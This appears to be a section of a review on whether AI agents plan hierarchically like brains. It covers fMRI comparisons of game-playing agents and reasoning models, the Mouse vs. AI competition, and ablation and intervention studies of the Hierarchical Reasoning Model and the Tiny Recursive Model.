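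An agent without human cognitive limits might solve the same task in one pass. Researchers could test it again with a shorter memory, noise in its stored information, or less of the problem visible at a time. If its choices then follow the human pattern, its earlier difference from humans probably reflected its greater resources and does not show that it is unable to plan in levels.

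## Testing an agent on behaviour and brain activity together

An agent can match people's behaviour well and their brain activity badly, or the reverse. To test both, researchers must have people and agents play the same game, record the people's brain activity as they play, and score each agent against both the behaviour and the recordings. Few datasets allow this. The most useful so far comes from 32 adults who learned unfamiliar video games in an fMRI scanner, and three research groups have used it to test different agents.

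### Learning unknown rules in the scanner

The scans come from *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues, 2023). Each person played six games with nine levels each. A level lasted 60 seconds and restarted after every win or loss within that time. The next level then began whether or not the player had won. The games appeared as coloured squares on a grid, and the colours gave no hint of what a square did. Players had to find out which squares killed them, which they could collect and what counted as winning.

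In Zelda, for example, the player fetches a key and takes it to a door while enemies wander around. In later levels, the player needs up to three keys, or characters that run away have the keys. In Bait, the player pushes boxes into deadly holes to clear a path, and in some later levels has to make the key by pushing metal into a mould. New rules kept appearing, so the players went on learning throughout the session.

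Tomov's group compared the scans with two agents. The first, the Explore–Model–Plan Agent (EMPA), keeps a theory of the game, meaning a set of explicit rules about what happens when objects meet. It starts with many possible rules and lowers the probability of those that conflict with what it observes. For example, its possible rules might be that orange squares kill the player, block the way or can be collected. If the player touches an orange square and the square moves into the inventory, only the last rule fits. EMPA then plans by simulating sequences of moves under its current rules. The second agent, a deep Q-network, adjusts its weights gradually and has no explicit rules.

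The researchers found signals that matched EMPA's theory in prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They found signs of theory revision there too, and in occipital cortex, which contains the early visual areas, and the fusiform gyrus, which is on the underside of the brain and helps to recognise objects. The theory signals strengthened briefly during revisions.

A rule is more abstract than the position of a square because it holds wherever the square is, so these results bear on a hierarchy of abstraction with rules at the front of the brain and visual detail at the back. During revisions of the theory, the estimated influence ran from prefrontal to posterior regions. Tomov and colleagues propose a loop in which prefrontal cortex shapes predictions in visual areas, which compute the prediction errors and send them forward to change the theory. Their estimate supports only the front-to-back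 half of this loop. It also depends on a statistical model of slow blood signals, as Koechlin's estimate of influence within the frontal lobe did.

The deep Q-network was a weak baseline. When Botos and colleagues reused its code, they found seven programming errors, including one that limited random exploration to two of the network's six actions. They corrected the errors and searched 256 combinations of training settings for each game. A list of numbers encoding EMPA's theory still predicted brain activity better than a layer of the corrected network in 19 of 23 regions. A sign test gives p < 0.002, but it wrongly assumes that neighbouring regions are independent.

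Both sets of scores were also below 0.01, and only small clusters in visual cortex survived correction for the number of voxels tested. The theory still scored higher than the network, but the prefrontal signal did not stand out. The reanalysis used 21 of the 32 people and stricter controls, so it may have missed a weak effect.

### How closely the agents play like people

Botos's group added EfficientZero, an agent that learns how a game responds to each action and uses this to search ahead. They also tested eight reasoning models (five from Alibaba's Qwen family and three from DeepSeek), language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. At each step, a model received the colour and position of every object, the score and the inventory as text, and replied with a move. Its earlier observations, moves and reasoning stayed in the conversation, so it could learn the rules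 without any change to its weights.

The main behavioural measure was discovery time, the number of steps a player takes to win a level for the first time. To compare an agent with people, the researchers took the logarithm of each time and computed the earth mover's distance between the two distributions. This is the average gap between the two sets of log times when both are sorted from shortest to longest. If people took 20, 60 and 100 steps on three levels and an agent took 40, 120 and 200, every gap would be ln 2, so the distance would be about 0.69.

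| Player | Distance from human discovery times | Median steps per later win on the same level | Alignment score in visual areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 32 | |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 | below 0.01 (theory only) |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | 40 | below 0.015 |
| Deep Q-network | 3.07 | 189 | below 0.01 |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 | about 0.07 to 0.10 for the best |

DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to people, with a distance of 0.28. Judging by the step counts, the distance uses natural logarithms, so 0.28 corresponds to a typical difference of a factor of about 1.3, compared with about 22 for the deep Q-network.

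EfficientZero's distance includes the steps it spent on easier warm-up levels, but the reasoning models' distances don't include the text they were trained on. Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for what the models had already learned. People also arrive with years of experience, so the models may be a fairer match for them than an agent that starts from nothing. However, the measure does not show that the models learn faster.

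Levels that an agent never wins have no discovery time, so the distance excludes them. DeepSeek V4-Flash had the largest distance of the eight models, yet it won 59 per cent of its levels, more than V4-Pro. DeepSeek V3.2 won the most, at 65 per cent, almost the same as EMPA's 64. People won 75 per cent, but they moved on after a minute whether or not they had won, while the agents had to win twice in a row to reach the next level.

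The reasoning models were less like people once they knew how to win. Some repeated the route of their first win, even after writing down a shorter one. For example, a model that had first won by going to the door, then to the key and back to the door would make the same detour on later wins. This habit was weaker in the larger Qwen models and almost absent from the DeepSeek models, so it is not a general feature of reasoning models. On later wins, EMPA was closer to people than any of the eight reasoning models.

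Taking the shorter route shows that an agent can plan with the rules it has learned, but not that it uses subgoals, because a flat planner that searches over single moves would also find that route.

The length of the models' written reasoning can substitute for response times. In one run of DeepSeek V3.2 on Bait, the reasoning was long at the start of each attempt and whenever an object behaved in a new way, then shrank to short notes as the model carried out its plan. In a Zelda run, the same model worked out that one object was 8 steps away and another 15, and chose to fetch the nearer one first. This could reflect planning in levels, but an agent that writes more when something surprises it would produce the same pattern. A stricter test would use only moments when nothing new happens, and compare the length of the reasoning just after the model reaches a subgoal with its length midway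 to one.

### What the brain score responds to

The models' good play depended on rereading their own reasoning. When Botos and colleagues removed that reasoning from the conversation and turned off the reasoning mode, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 65 to 18 per cent of levels won, and the range across the eight models changed from 11–65 per cent to 13–31 per cent. The brain comparison used the condition without reasoning because the researchers recorded activations before the models wrote anything. The behavioural and brain scores therefore come from the same weights under different conditions.

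The models' brain scores were still much higher than those of the other agents in visual areas and, by a similar factor, in frontal, parietal and motor regions. Surprisingly, models that read text predicted visual cortex better than agents trained on the game grids. Botos and colleagues suggest that the models' broad knowledge explains this, and cite evidence that language captures much of how people judge what they see.

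Object positions alone might explain the predictions of brain activity, because the text gives the position of every object and what a player sees depends on those positions. The controls do not include a regression on the positions alone. This baseline matters because, in Harel's study of Super Mario Bros., the console's memory predicted brain activity nearly as well as a trained network did. An untrained language model cannot replace the regression, because random weights may scramble the positions.

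Tests with shuffled activations and shortened histories had already shown that the match follows moment-to-moment events and depends little on the past. Scores were also similar whether the prompt contained only the available moves, general hints about such games or the complete rules. A match based on a theory of the game, like the one Tomov's group looked for, should have changed when the model received the right theory.

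These results support Botos and colleagues' view that the score reflects the current state of the game and not planning, because the score hardly changed when the model gained or lost information needed for planning. The model's activations could still contain some planning, since a language model may begin to work out its next move while it reads the state.

The models also ranked differently on the two tests. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a medium-sized model, predicted brain activity best in every group of regions, ahead of V4-Pro, which had the most human-like discovery times. DeepSeek V3.2, which won the most levels, had lower brain scores than V4-Pro and the Qwen models. Across all the agents, those that played more like people tended to predict brain activity better, but the large gap between the reinforcement-learning agents and the reasoning models could produce that trend by itself.

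In the seven models with brain scores, visual regions matched early-to-middle layers best, and frontal and parietal regions matched later ones, which is the direction a layer-area ordering predicts. However, the researchers rescaled each region's scores to the same average and spread, which hides whether the best layer led by a wide margin or by less than the noise. They also did not test the order statistically.

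The early layers of a text model do not perform the same functions as early visual cortex, either. Visual regions may match layers that still explicitly represent separate objects and positions, while frontal regions may match layers that have combined them, but the maps alone are not enough to confirm this.

### Why a second analysis gave lower scores

Oota and colleagues used the same scans, from all 32 people, to test models that receive the game's images. Without instructions, UI-TARS averaged 0.027 across the whole cortex, close to the vision-language model's 0.029 and well above EMPA's 0.013 and the deep Q-network's 0.005. When instructed to choose or discuss a move, the vision-language model reached 0.047 and UI-TARS 0.045.

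Both baselines summarised their agents coarsely. For EMPA, the researchers used eight numbers, such as how surprising the latest event was and whether the theory had just changed. For the deep Q-network, they used how often it chose each action in a run, rather than the activations of its layers. The score of 0.005 is therefore weak evidence about whether the network's internal processing resembles the brain's.

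Oota's 0.029 and Botos's 0.07 to 0.10 could both be correct. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of voxels, because a whole-cortex average includes many regions that respond weakly to the game. Botos's group reported visual areas separately and picked the best layer for each person, which raises the average. The inputs also differed, since Botos's models received exact object positions while Oota's had to find the objects in four small pictures.

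The choice of voxels cannot explain the whole difference between the studies, since Oota's vision-language model scored only 0.047 in early visual regions even with instructions. Data preparation also matters. When Oota's group prewhitened the scans, using the same people and models, EMPA's score rose from 0.013 to 0.024, while the vision-language model's fell from 0.047 to between 0.030 and 0.033. Correlations from different studies are therefore not comparable unless the pipelines match. Botos's group also controlled for button presses and Oota's did not, but this should have lowered Botos's scores relative to Oota's. The number of people probably mattered little, because Botos's group found similar results in the 11 people they left out of their main brain analysis.

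Instructions raised the scores about 2 to 2.5 times as much in frontal, parietal and motor-planning regions as in early visual ones. Both main instructions asked for a recommended move, one with reasons for it and the other after an analysis of the scene. Comparing them therefore does not separate a stage that sets goals from one that carries them out, and the larger gains do not establish that the instructions brought out the models' planning.

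Variance partitioning showed the greatest contrast between UI-TARS and the vision-language model in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. In UI-TARS, the request for a move contributed 34 per cent of the joint explained variance there on its own, and the scene analysis contributed −14 per cent. In the vision-language model, the figures were 13 and 4 per cent. A second pair of models showed a similar but weaker contrast. Training a model to act may therefore change which of its information matches the brain, even when the total score stays the same.

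But the models mostly chose different moves from the players whose brain activity they predicted. In Bait, the vision-language model recommended the player's move 24.5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. Its best result was 35.2 per cent in Zelda, where chance was 20 per cent.

It is also unclear how closely the features followed the game. In the methods, Oota and colleagues describe new features for every two-second scan, but in an appendix on predicting players' moves they say the representations are constant within each level. If the representations were also constant in the brain analysis, the scores would mostly reflect differences between levels.

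In both models, visual areas best matched earlier layers than the parietal and prefrontal regions did, which suggests an order, but the order of the parietal and prefrontal regions differed. In the vision-language model, prefrontal regions best matched layer 18 and the parietal region matched the last layer, 28. In UI-TARS, the parietal region best matched layer 18 and prefrontal regions matched layer 21.

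### Mice and agents in the same virtual woodland

Animal recordings allow a similar comparison at the level of single neurons. The Mouse vs. AI competition at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, scored every entry on both its behaviour and how well it predicted neural activity.

*Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a mouse, with its head held still, runs on a floating ball to move through a virtual landscape of trees and grass. The mouse has five seconds to reach a grey object that can appear up to 30 degrees to either side. Mice took about 13 sessions to learn the task, and expert mice routinely succeeded on more than 70 per cent of trials. The agents learned the same task by reinforcement learning, using greyscale images from the same environment.

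The behavioural score was the average of two numbers, an agent's mean success rate across visual conditions and its rate in the worst condition. The conditions included fog and three disturbances that entrants did not see in advance. For the neural score, the organisers replayed the mice's view through each trained agent and fitted a linear regression from each layer to the recorded neurons. The score was

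max over l of ρ(l),

where ρ(l) is the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity across neurons for layer l. The hidden test data covered more than 50,000 neurons in up to eight visual areas of three mice.

Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) won both tracks with different networks, which they describe in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*. Their network with two convolutional layers scored 95.4 per cent on behaviour, while a 24-layer network scored 66.0 per cent. Their best network for neural prediction had 16 convolutional layers and scored 0.1517, while a two-layer network came 13th with 0.1451. Most of the deep networks they entered for neural prediction scored between 89 and 91 per cent on behaviour.

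Pham and colleagues conclude that robust behaviour favours simple networks, whereas matching the brain takes depth and capacity. The behavioural gap is large enough to support the first claim for this task, but the neural gap between the deep and shallow networks is only 0.0066. Nine versions of the deep network, saved at different points in training, scored between 0.1467 and 0.1517, so choosing a different version could change the score almost as much as switching to the shallow network. The version with the least training, about 60,000 steps, scored within 0.005 of the one with about 1.14 million. An untrained control would show how much of the score depends on training.

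Pham and colleagues also compare their network's depth to the hierarchy of the mammalian visual cortex. The competition score cannot test this comparison, because it keeps only the best layer and averages over neurons from all areas. The mouse may also be a poor animal for such a test, because its visual areas look more like a broad, parallel arrangement than a sequence of stages, according to *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization* (2019).

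The behavioural score did not measure similarity to mice either, because it rewarded success even where mice fail. Part of the winning network's lead came from rescaling its input, which compensates for changes in brightness and raised its score from 91.8 to 95.4 per cent. A better measure would compare mice and agents on their pattern of successes and failures across conditions, or on the paths they take.

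### Separating planning from perception

In both the human and the mouse data, an agent's rank on behaviour did not determine its rank on brain activity, so researchers need to run both tests and report them separately. Neither test has yet examined a hierarchy of planning. EMPA has a planning component, but the brain comparisons used only information about its theory and the events that changed that theory. Botos's models wrote plans during play, but the recordings came from before they wrote anything. The mouse task had a single visible target and no intermediate goals.

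The video games contain subgoals, such as getting the key in Zelda, but players must also perceive, move and discover the rules. Botos and colleagues recommend pairs of games that differ in only one demand. One pair could share a map and route, but in one game the player must collect a square to open the door, while in the other the square does nothing. Players would see nearly the same screens and press nearly the same keys, but only one game would require a subgoal. Showing all the rules at the start would remove the need to discover them.

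Researchers would also have to record the agent's activations while it plans. At each important choice, they could give a language model the player's history, record its activations as it writes a plan, and then continue with the player's actual next move. The model would follow the player's game while still doing its own planning. The comparison would still need a flat agent, one without levels, that has the same information and similar skill. The result would support a planning hierarchy shared by the agent and the brain if features that represent the current target improved predictions of frontal activity only when the game required a subgoal, and only for the agent with levels.

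Even with these changes, the present games could not test every kind of hierarchy. Botos and colleagues note that no rule in these games ever reverses. A game in which a safe square suddenly became deadly would test levels of control by showing whether players and agents can replace a rule while keeping the rest of their plan.

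## Removing the hierarchy from the agent to see whether it matters

To test the strongest of the four claims set out earlier, that an agent reasons as it does because of its levels, researchers need to remove the levels. They have done this most thoroughly with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence published in June 2025. HRM is a puzzle solver, not a full agent. It receives a whole puzzle and returns a whole answer, so nothing it does changes what it sees next. But its two levels are explicit, its code is public, and its designers offered brain data to support the design.

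### Two modules at two speeds

HRM has 27 million adjustable weights. Its two modules have the same design, four transformer layers each, and differ in how often they run. Each keeps a state, a set of numbers that it updates as it works. In one cycle the fast module updates its state T times, and then the slow module updates once:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times
z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

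Here z_L is the state of the fast, "low-level" module, z_H is the state of the slow, "high-level" module, f_L and f_H are the two networks, and x is the encoded puzzle. After N cycles, an output stage reads the answer from z_H alone.

The main experiments set T and N to 2, so one pass contains four fast updates and two slow ones. The model then starts another pass from the states it has reached, up to 16 times. During training, it receives a correction after every pass. This refinement loop around the two modules would work just as well around a single network.

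Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as handling abstract planning and the fast one as handling details. The fast module settles into a stable state, the slow module updates using the result, and that update gives the fast module a new problem. With about 1,000 training examples, HRM solved 55.0 per cent of very hard Sudokus and 74.5 per cent of large mazes. It also solved 40.3 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. A plain transformer of the same size scored 0, 0 and 21.0 per cent on the same tasks.

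HRM's errors fit the planner description poorly. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail a puzzle with a single unknown cell. Its answers tended to become correct suddenly at one critical step rather than improve steadily. Ren and Liu conclude that the model appears to guess. They trace the failures on easy puzzles to a violation of the assumption that its states settle. HRM should stay at the answer once it has found it, but it sometimes moves away.

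### The participation ratio

The participation ratio is the count of independent directions that Wang and colleagues offered as evidence of a likeness to the brain. Activity recorded at many moments forms a cloud of points, and the eigenvalues λ of its covariance matrix give the variance along each of the cloud's independent axes. The ratio is

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

With eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the sum is 6 and the sum of squares is 18, so the ratio of the squared sum to the sum of squares is 36/18 = 2.0. The cloud has three axes, but one dominates, so it counts as two-dimensional. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3.

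Over 100 Sudoku puzzles, the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a module's activity occupies, was 89.95 for the slow module and 30.22 for the fast one. With random weights, the values were 40.75 and 42.09. Wang and colleagues say the trained model's slow-to-fast ratio of 2.98 closely matches the ratio of about 2.25 between higher and lower areas of mouse cortex.

Two modules can be ordered in only two ways, so chance alone would give the mouse-like order half the time. Someone who found the opposite order, with a smaller ratio in the slow module, could also have cited support from neuroscience. Barrett and Miller (2026), in a perspective article in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, describe the cortex as compressing sensory signals into fewer dimensions.

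The untrained control links the difference between the modules to training. To link it to the hierarchy, researchers would need to compare the agent with a trained model that has no hierarchy. Wang and colleagues call their evidence correlational and suggest limiting the slow module's dimensionality as a test. They did not try this because the limit might disturb training in other ways. Researchers could avoid that problem by removing directions from the slow module's state after training, when the weights no longer change.

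The figure of 2.98 also depends on the number of puzzles. As Wang and colleagues went from 10 puzzles to 100, the slow module's participation ratio rose while the fast module's stayed level, so the two modules would have looked more alike with fewer puzzles. A simple explanation is that the slow state holds the answer to the current puzzle. If the answers were all equally far apart, 10 of them would have a participation ratio of 9 and 100 would have a ratio of 99, which is the maximum for 100 points and not far from the measured 89.95. If this is right, the participation ratio largely reflects the number of puzzles, and running 1,000 of them would be a quick check.

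The mouse figure is a different measure, taken from *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (2024). Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed recordings from 43 cortical regions in mice that turned a wheel to centre a picture on a screen. They sorted the trials into 16 conditions by combining four two-way variables: the side of the picture, its contrast, which side was more likely in that block of trials, and how much the mouse was whisking. They then averaged each neuron's firing within each condition and computed the participation ratio of those 16 averages for each region. The ratio ranged from about 2 to about 5.5 and rose with a region's position in a ranking based on anatomical connections (a rank correlation of 0.75).

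A mouse value describes how an area separates 16 kinds of trial, while an HRM value describes how a module's state varies during 100 different puzzles. The mouse ratio also depends on which two areas one compares. Because the values range from 2 to 5.5, the ratio could be anything from 1 to about 2.7.

Posani and colleagues also measured dimensionality by testing how many divisions of the conditions into two groups a simple linear readout could make. Every area scored above 90 per cent of the maximum, so this measure gave no comparable hierarchy. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate*, the title of the version published in *Nature* has "highly separable" instead of "always high-dimensional". As an article in The Transmitter points out, neuroscience has no universal definition of dimensionality, and the same activity can be high-dimensional by one definition and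 low-dimensional by another.

A higher ratio is also an unexpected sign of abstraction. Posani and colleagues cite work that links high dimensionality to flexibility and memory capacity, and low dimensionality to abstraction and generalisation. If later stages drop detail, one might expect the slow module to vary along fewer directions than the fast one. Its larger ratio is at least as consistent with storing specific answers as with representing an abstract plan.

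### Replacing two modules with one

The plain transformer that scored so badly in Wang and colleagues' comparison lacked both the two levels and the refinement loop, so the comparison could not show how much either contributed to HRM's advantage.

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM with and without its hierarchy in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. Researchers first confirmed that the model works, measuring a score of 32 per cent on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They then replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system, including the loop. With no tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM.

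Changing the loop had a much larger effect. Going from one refinement pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using more passes during training. When the researchers allowed only one pass at test time, a model trained with up to 16 passes still beat a model trained with one by more than 15 points.

Defenders of the hierarchy can reply that HRM still scored slightly higher. The two designs scored the same with a single pass, but HRM led with more passes, although its lead shrank as the number of passes grew. Changing the number of fast and slow steps in either direction made HRM worse. The test also used puzzles for which the hierarchy may matter little. Wang and colleagues had found that extra computation hardly helped on ARC-AGI, whose solutions need only a few transformations, and helped more on Sudoku, which can require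 a long search. In their experiments on 3.8 million Sudoku puzzles, standard architectures stopped improving as they grew deeper, while HRM came close to perfect accuracy.

However, the transformer's settings were not tuned, and it did less computation. One pass of HRM runs its modules six times, for 24 layers of processing, while a transformer of the same size runs its eight layers once. ARC Prize notes that this may explain part of the gap.

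In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and tested the model on Sudoku, where a hierarchy had the better chance of helping. They enlarged the fast module to eight layers, ran it once per pass, and kept a single state. The flat version performed as well as the original or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. The result also weakens the argument from computation, since the flat version did about a third as much computation per pass.

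ARC Prize found another reason to doubt that the slow module works out abstract rules. HRM receives one input grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, rather than all of a task's examples together, and during training it learns which transformation belongs to which code. It therefore cannot attempt a puzzle whose code was not in its training data. When ARC Prize trained the model only on the examples from the 400 evaluation tasks, it still reached 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent when the other 560 tasks were included. Much of what looks like inferring a rule at test time happens during training, as the weights adjust to particular tasks.

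### A smaller model with the same loop

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) went further with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), reinterpreting HRM's two states without reference to the brain. On this account, z_H is the current draft of the answer and z_L is scratch work. A model needs both because without the draft it would have to store the answer in its scratch work, and without the scratch work it would lose the record of how it reached the draft. TRM uses a single two-layer network that updates the scratch work when its input includes the puzzle and the answer when it doesn't.

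TRM beat HRM on all four benchmarks with about a quarter of the weights or fewer: 87.4 per cent against 55.0 on Sudoku, 85.3 against 74.5 on mazes, 44.6 against 40.3 on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 against 5.0 on the harder ARC-AGI-2. (The best version for Sudoku replaced the transformer's attention with a simpler operation, which failed completely on mazes.) The comparison mixes several changes, though, and the variants that Jolicoeur-Martineau tested on Sudoku are more informative:

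| Model | Sudoku accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 |
| TRM: one network, two states | 87.4 |
| TRM with two separate networks | 82.4 |
| TRM with one state | 71.9 |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6 |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 56.5 |

A training shortcut in HRM explains most of the difference between its scores and TRM's. HRM corrects its weights using only the last update of each module, on the assumption that the states have settled by then, while TRM traces the error back through a whole cycle. With the shortcut restored, TRM scored about the same as HRM, so removing the hierarchy is not the main reason for TRM's success.

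The rows for networks and states bear on the hierarchy. Two separate networks did worse than one shared network, so dividing the work between specialised modules gave no advantage. Splitting the workings into several states, one for each step, also lowered the score, but a single state did much worse than two. Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the separate modules and the biological interpretation but kept the two speeds, so TRM still updates its workings six times for each update of the answer.

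It is not yet known why a second state helps. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes another design, the Simple Recursive Model, whose developers conjecture that the second state helps by giving the network access to earlier steps. They replaced it with a skip connection, which computes a summary of the starting state once per training step and adds it to every update of a single state. If they are right, the slow state serves as a reminder of earlier steps, which is a simpler job than planning.

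### Freezing and swapping the levels

Replacing a module requires training a new model, which may solve the task differently. Intervening on a trained model avoids this problem. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026), a study for the ICML machine-learning conference, combined both approaches.

Rodrigues and Kang first compared HRM with four other models on Sudoku. Two were recurrent transformers with a single state, which refine their answer to a puzzle over 16 steps. Both came close to HRM, and one solved slightly more puzzles than HRM did. The other two did much worse. One was an ordinary transformer that made a single pass, and the other was a recurrent network that read the puzzle in sequence without refining its answer. All four had broadly the same size and training as HRM, though Rodrigues and Kang used the published HRM rather than retraining it.

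They then altered the states of the published model as it worked. On Sudoku, setting the slow state to zero at the first of the 16 steps lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 points, and doing so at the last step lowered it by 26.0. Freezing the slow state early on lowered it by 9.1 points, while freezing the fast state had almost no effect. When they gave the model the slow state from another puzzle, its answer shifted towards that puzzle's clues and overwrote some of the digits given in its own puzzle.

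These results fit the view that the slow state holds the model's current answer. But part of the effect follows from the design. The model reads its answer from the slow state, so erasing that state just before the end would worsen the answers of any model built this way, whether or not the state held a plan.

On mazes, by contrast, inserting the fast state from another maze cut the rate of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step onwards. Inserting another maze's slow state did almost nothing until the last step, when it cut the rate by 26 points. So the fast state carries the path on mazes, whereas the slow state carries the answer on Sudoku. If the modules' speeds made one a planner and the other a worker, their roles should not depend on the puzzle. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the hierarchy is valuable because it gives researchers two states that they can alter separately,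 and that it is not what makes HRM strong.

They also tested what each state contains with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a chosen fact from the activations. Probes for whether a Sudoku cell broke a row, column or box rule were right 87.5 to 88.3 per cent of the time on the slow state and 87.1 to 88.2 per cent on the fast state. Rule violations were therefore about equally easy to read from both levels, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one level handles rules and the other handles details.

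A probe can read a fact from a model's state even if the model doesn't use that fact. Rodrigues and Kang deleted the directions that the probes relied on, and performance changed about as little as when they deleted random directions. They also rewrote the activations as thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment. Deleting the 50 strongest features lowered Sudoku performance by 3.63 points, compared with 3.40 for 50 random features. The model's working information is spread widely, so a search for a few "plan" features in the slow module would probably fail, and finding a plan there with a probe would be weak evidence by itself that the model uses it.

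### A procedure for other agents

The same steps apply to an agent with levels, such as a game player in which one network sets targets and another chooses keypresses.

Researchers should first compare the hierarchical agent with a flat one that matches it in number of weights and computation, though a single flat agent often cannot match both. For HRM, an eight-layer transformer matches the size. Running it three times per pass would also match the computation, but would add recurrence. Researchers can train both versions and compare each with the hierarchical agent. Every version should get the same tuning effort, and several training runs from different random starts would show whether a gap of 5 points exceeds the usual variation. The tasks should include some that require long planning, because otherwise a useful hierarchy will look the same as a useless one.

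Researchers can also intervene on the trained agent by holding the upper level's state constant for a stretch of play, or by replacing it with the state from another game. If the upper level sets subgoals, an agent that receives the state for "fetch the key" while standing beside the door should go after the key and still move competently. A general collapse in play would be weaker evidence, because the lower level may never have encountered the substituted state in training. A control state from a similar moment, with the same subgoal, helps to separate these cases. In a language-model agent that writes plans, the equivalent test is to replace its plan with one from another level of the game. If its moves stay the same, the plan was not guiding them.

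Probes on each level can then show where information about the subgoal, the rules and the positions of objects is available. Each probe's score needs a baseline, because if 85 per cent of the cells in a puzzle break no rule, a probe that always predicts "no violation" is right 85 per cent of the time. Any direction that a probe finds also needs a deletion test, which compares the effect of deleting that direction with the effect of deleting random ones.

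The last step is to score every version against the brain recordings and compare the change in brain match with the change in performance:

| After removing the levels | Brain match falls | Brain match stays |
|---|---|---|
| Performance falls | The levels may support both | The agent needs its levels, but the match comes from something else |
| Performance stays | The match depends on levels that the agent does not need | The levels explain neither |

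The top left result needs one more control, because an agent that plays badly may match the brain less well for that reason alone. Researchers can damage another copy of the agent while leaving its levels intact, for example by adding noise to its input until it plays as badly as the agent without the hierarchy. If the copy's brain match falls just as far, the loss of the hierarchy was not the cause.

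HRM has not been through this last step. Wang and colleagues compared one number per module with published mouse values and did not score either module against recordings. The performance results put HRM in the bottom row, at least on Sudoku and ARC-AGI. TRM has two states but one shared network, so researchers could learn more with little effort by computing the participation ratio of each state. If the answer state's ratio were about three times that of the working state, the resemblance to mouse cortex would not depend on having separate slow and fast modules. Repeating the measurement on mazes, where the fast state carries the path, would test whether the larger ratio follows the slow module or the state that holds the solution.

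### Intervening on the brain's side

Researchers can rarely switch off a brain area in people, but they can control what the brain receives. They can use the model to choose stimuli that should drive a particular area and then see whether the area responds, instead of removing a level from the model.

Neuroscientists already use image generators to study single neurons. A generator produces pictures, the researchers record the neuron's response, and an algorithm adjusts the pictures to raise it. Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'* (2026) reports on work of this kind, which the Ponce Lab published in *Nature Neuroscience*. The study examines how neurons' preferences line up with objects and with textures at different stages of the visual system.

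With an agent, the steps would be as follows:

1. Fit an encoding model from each layer of the agent to each brain area, using recordings of people playing.
2. Search a large set of game situations for those in which the model predicts strong activity in one area, such as a lateral prefrontal region, and ordinary activity in another, such as V1.
3. Do the same with the flat rival, and with the layer that the claimed hierarchy assigns to the other area.
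4. Show all the chosen situations to the same people, in random order, and measure the responses.

The claimed layer-area ordering gains support if situations from the matching layer separate the two areas better than those from both the mismatched layer and the flat agent. The most useful situations are those where the two agents make opposite predictions, because one must then be wrong.

Because encoding models can transfer poorly, the search should first cover situations from levels used to fit the regression, and only then situations from new levels. The Mario networks, for example, lost most of their accuracy on new levels. Playing complicates the last step, because a player may not reach the chosen situation. Starting each trial from a saved game state solves this. It also gives every player the same first moments, which the experimenters can repeat to estimate the noise ceiling.

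For HRM, researchers could look for pairs of Sudokus that leave the fast module in similar states and the slow module in different ones, and scan people as they solve them. If the slow module resembles higher cortical areas, activity should differ more between the paired puzzles in those areas than in early visual areas. The two puzzles would need to look equally full and be equally hard for people, since both properties affect brain activity regardless of the model.

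## What a match does and does not show about the agent

Suppose layer 3 of a game-playing agent predicts activity in some brain area, X, better than the agent's other layers do, and the result has survived every control. It is tempting to conclude that the agent represents what X represents, at the same level of abstraction. The argument runs as follows:

1. Layer 3 best predicts the activity of area X.
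2. It does so because layer 3 and area X carry the same information about the game.
3. The agent uses that information when it chooses its actions.
4. Area X represents something known, such as a threat to the player.
5. Layer 3 and area X arrive at it by the same mechanism.
6. Layer 3's position in the network and X's position in the brain both measure how abstract their contents are.
7. Therefore, the agent represents what area X represents, at the same level of abstraction.

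The scans support only the first statement. Even if each of the next five were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be only about 33 per cent likely (0.8⁵).

### Where the argument can fail

Activity in a network layer and a brain area can vary together because both respond to what is on the screen. Höfling and colleagues argue that natural scenes are so regular that brains and networks may converge on general-purpose features suited to those scenes, while still solving particular tasks in different ways. A moderate alignment score might then reflect mostly those general features. The problem is probably worse for games, which build every screen from a small stock of images.

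Another possible cause is the number of independent directions in which a network's activity varies. Elmoznino and Bonner (2022), cited in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), found that networks with more of these directions predicted visual cortex better, whatever their size, depth or training. Layer 3 might therefore outperform the other layers only because its activity varies in more directions, which gives the regression more independent signals to combine.

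As with a probe, the match may also come from information the agent doesn't use. If layer 4 gives zero weight to the layer 3 units that track the number of aliens left, those units never affect which button the agent presses, but the regression can still use them to predict activity in a brain area.

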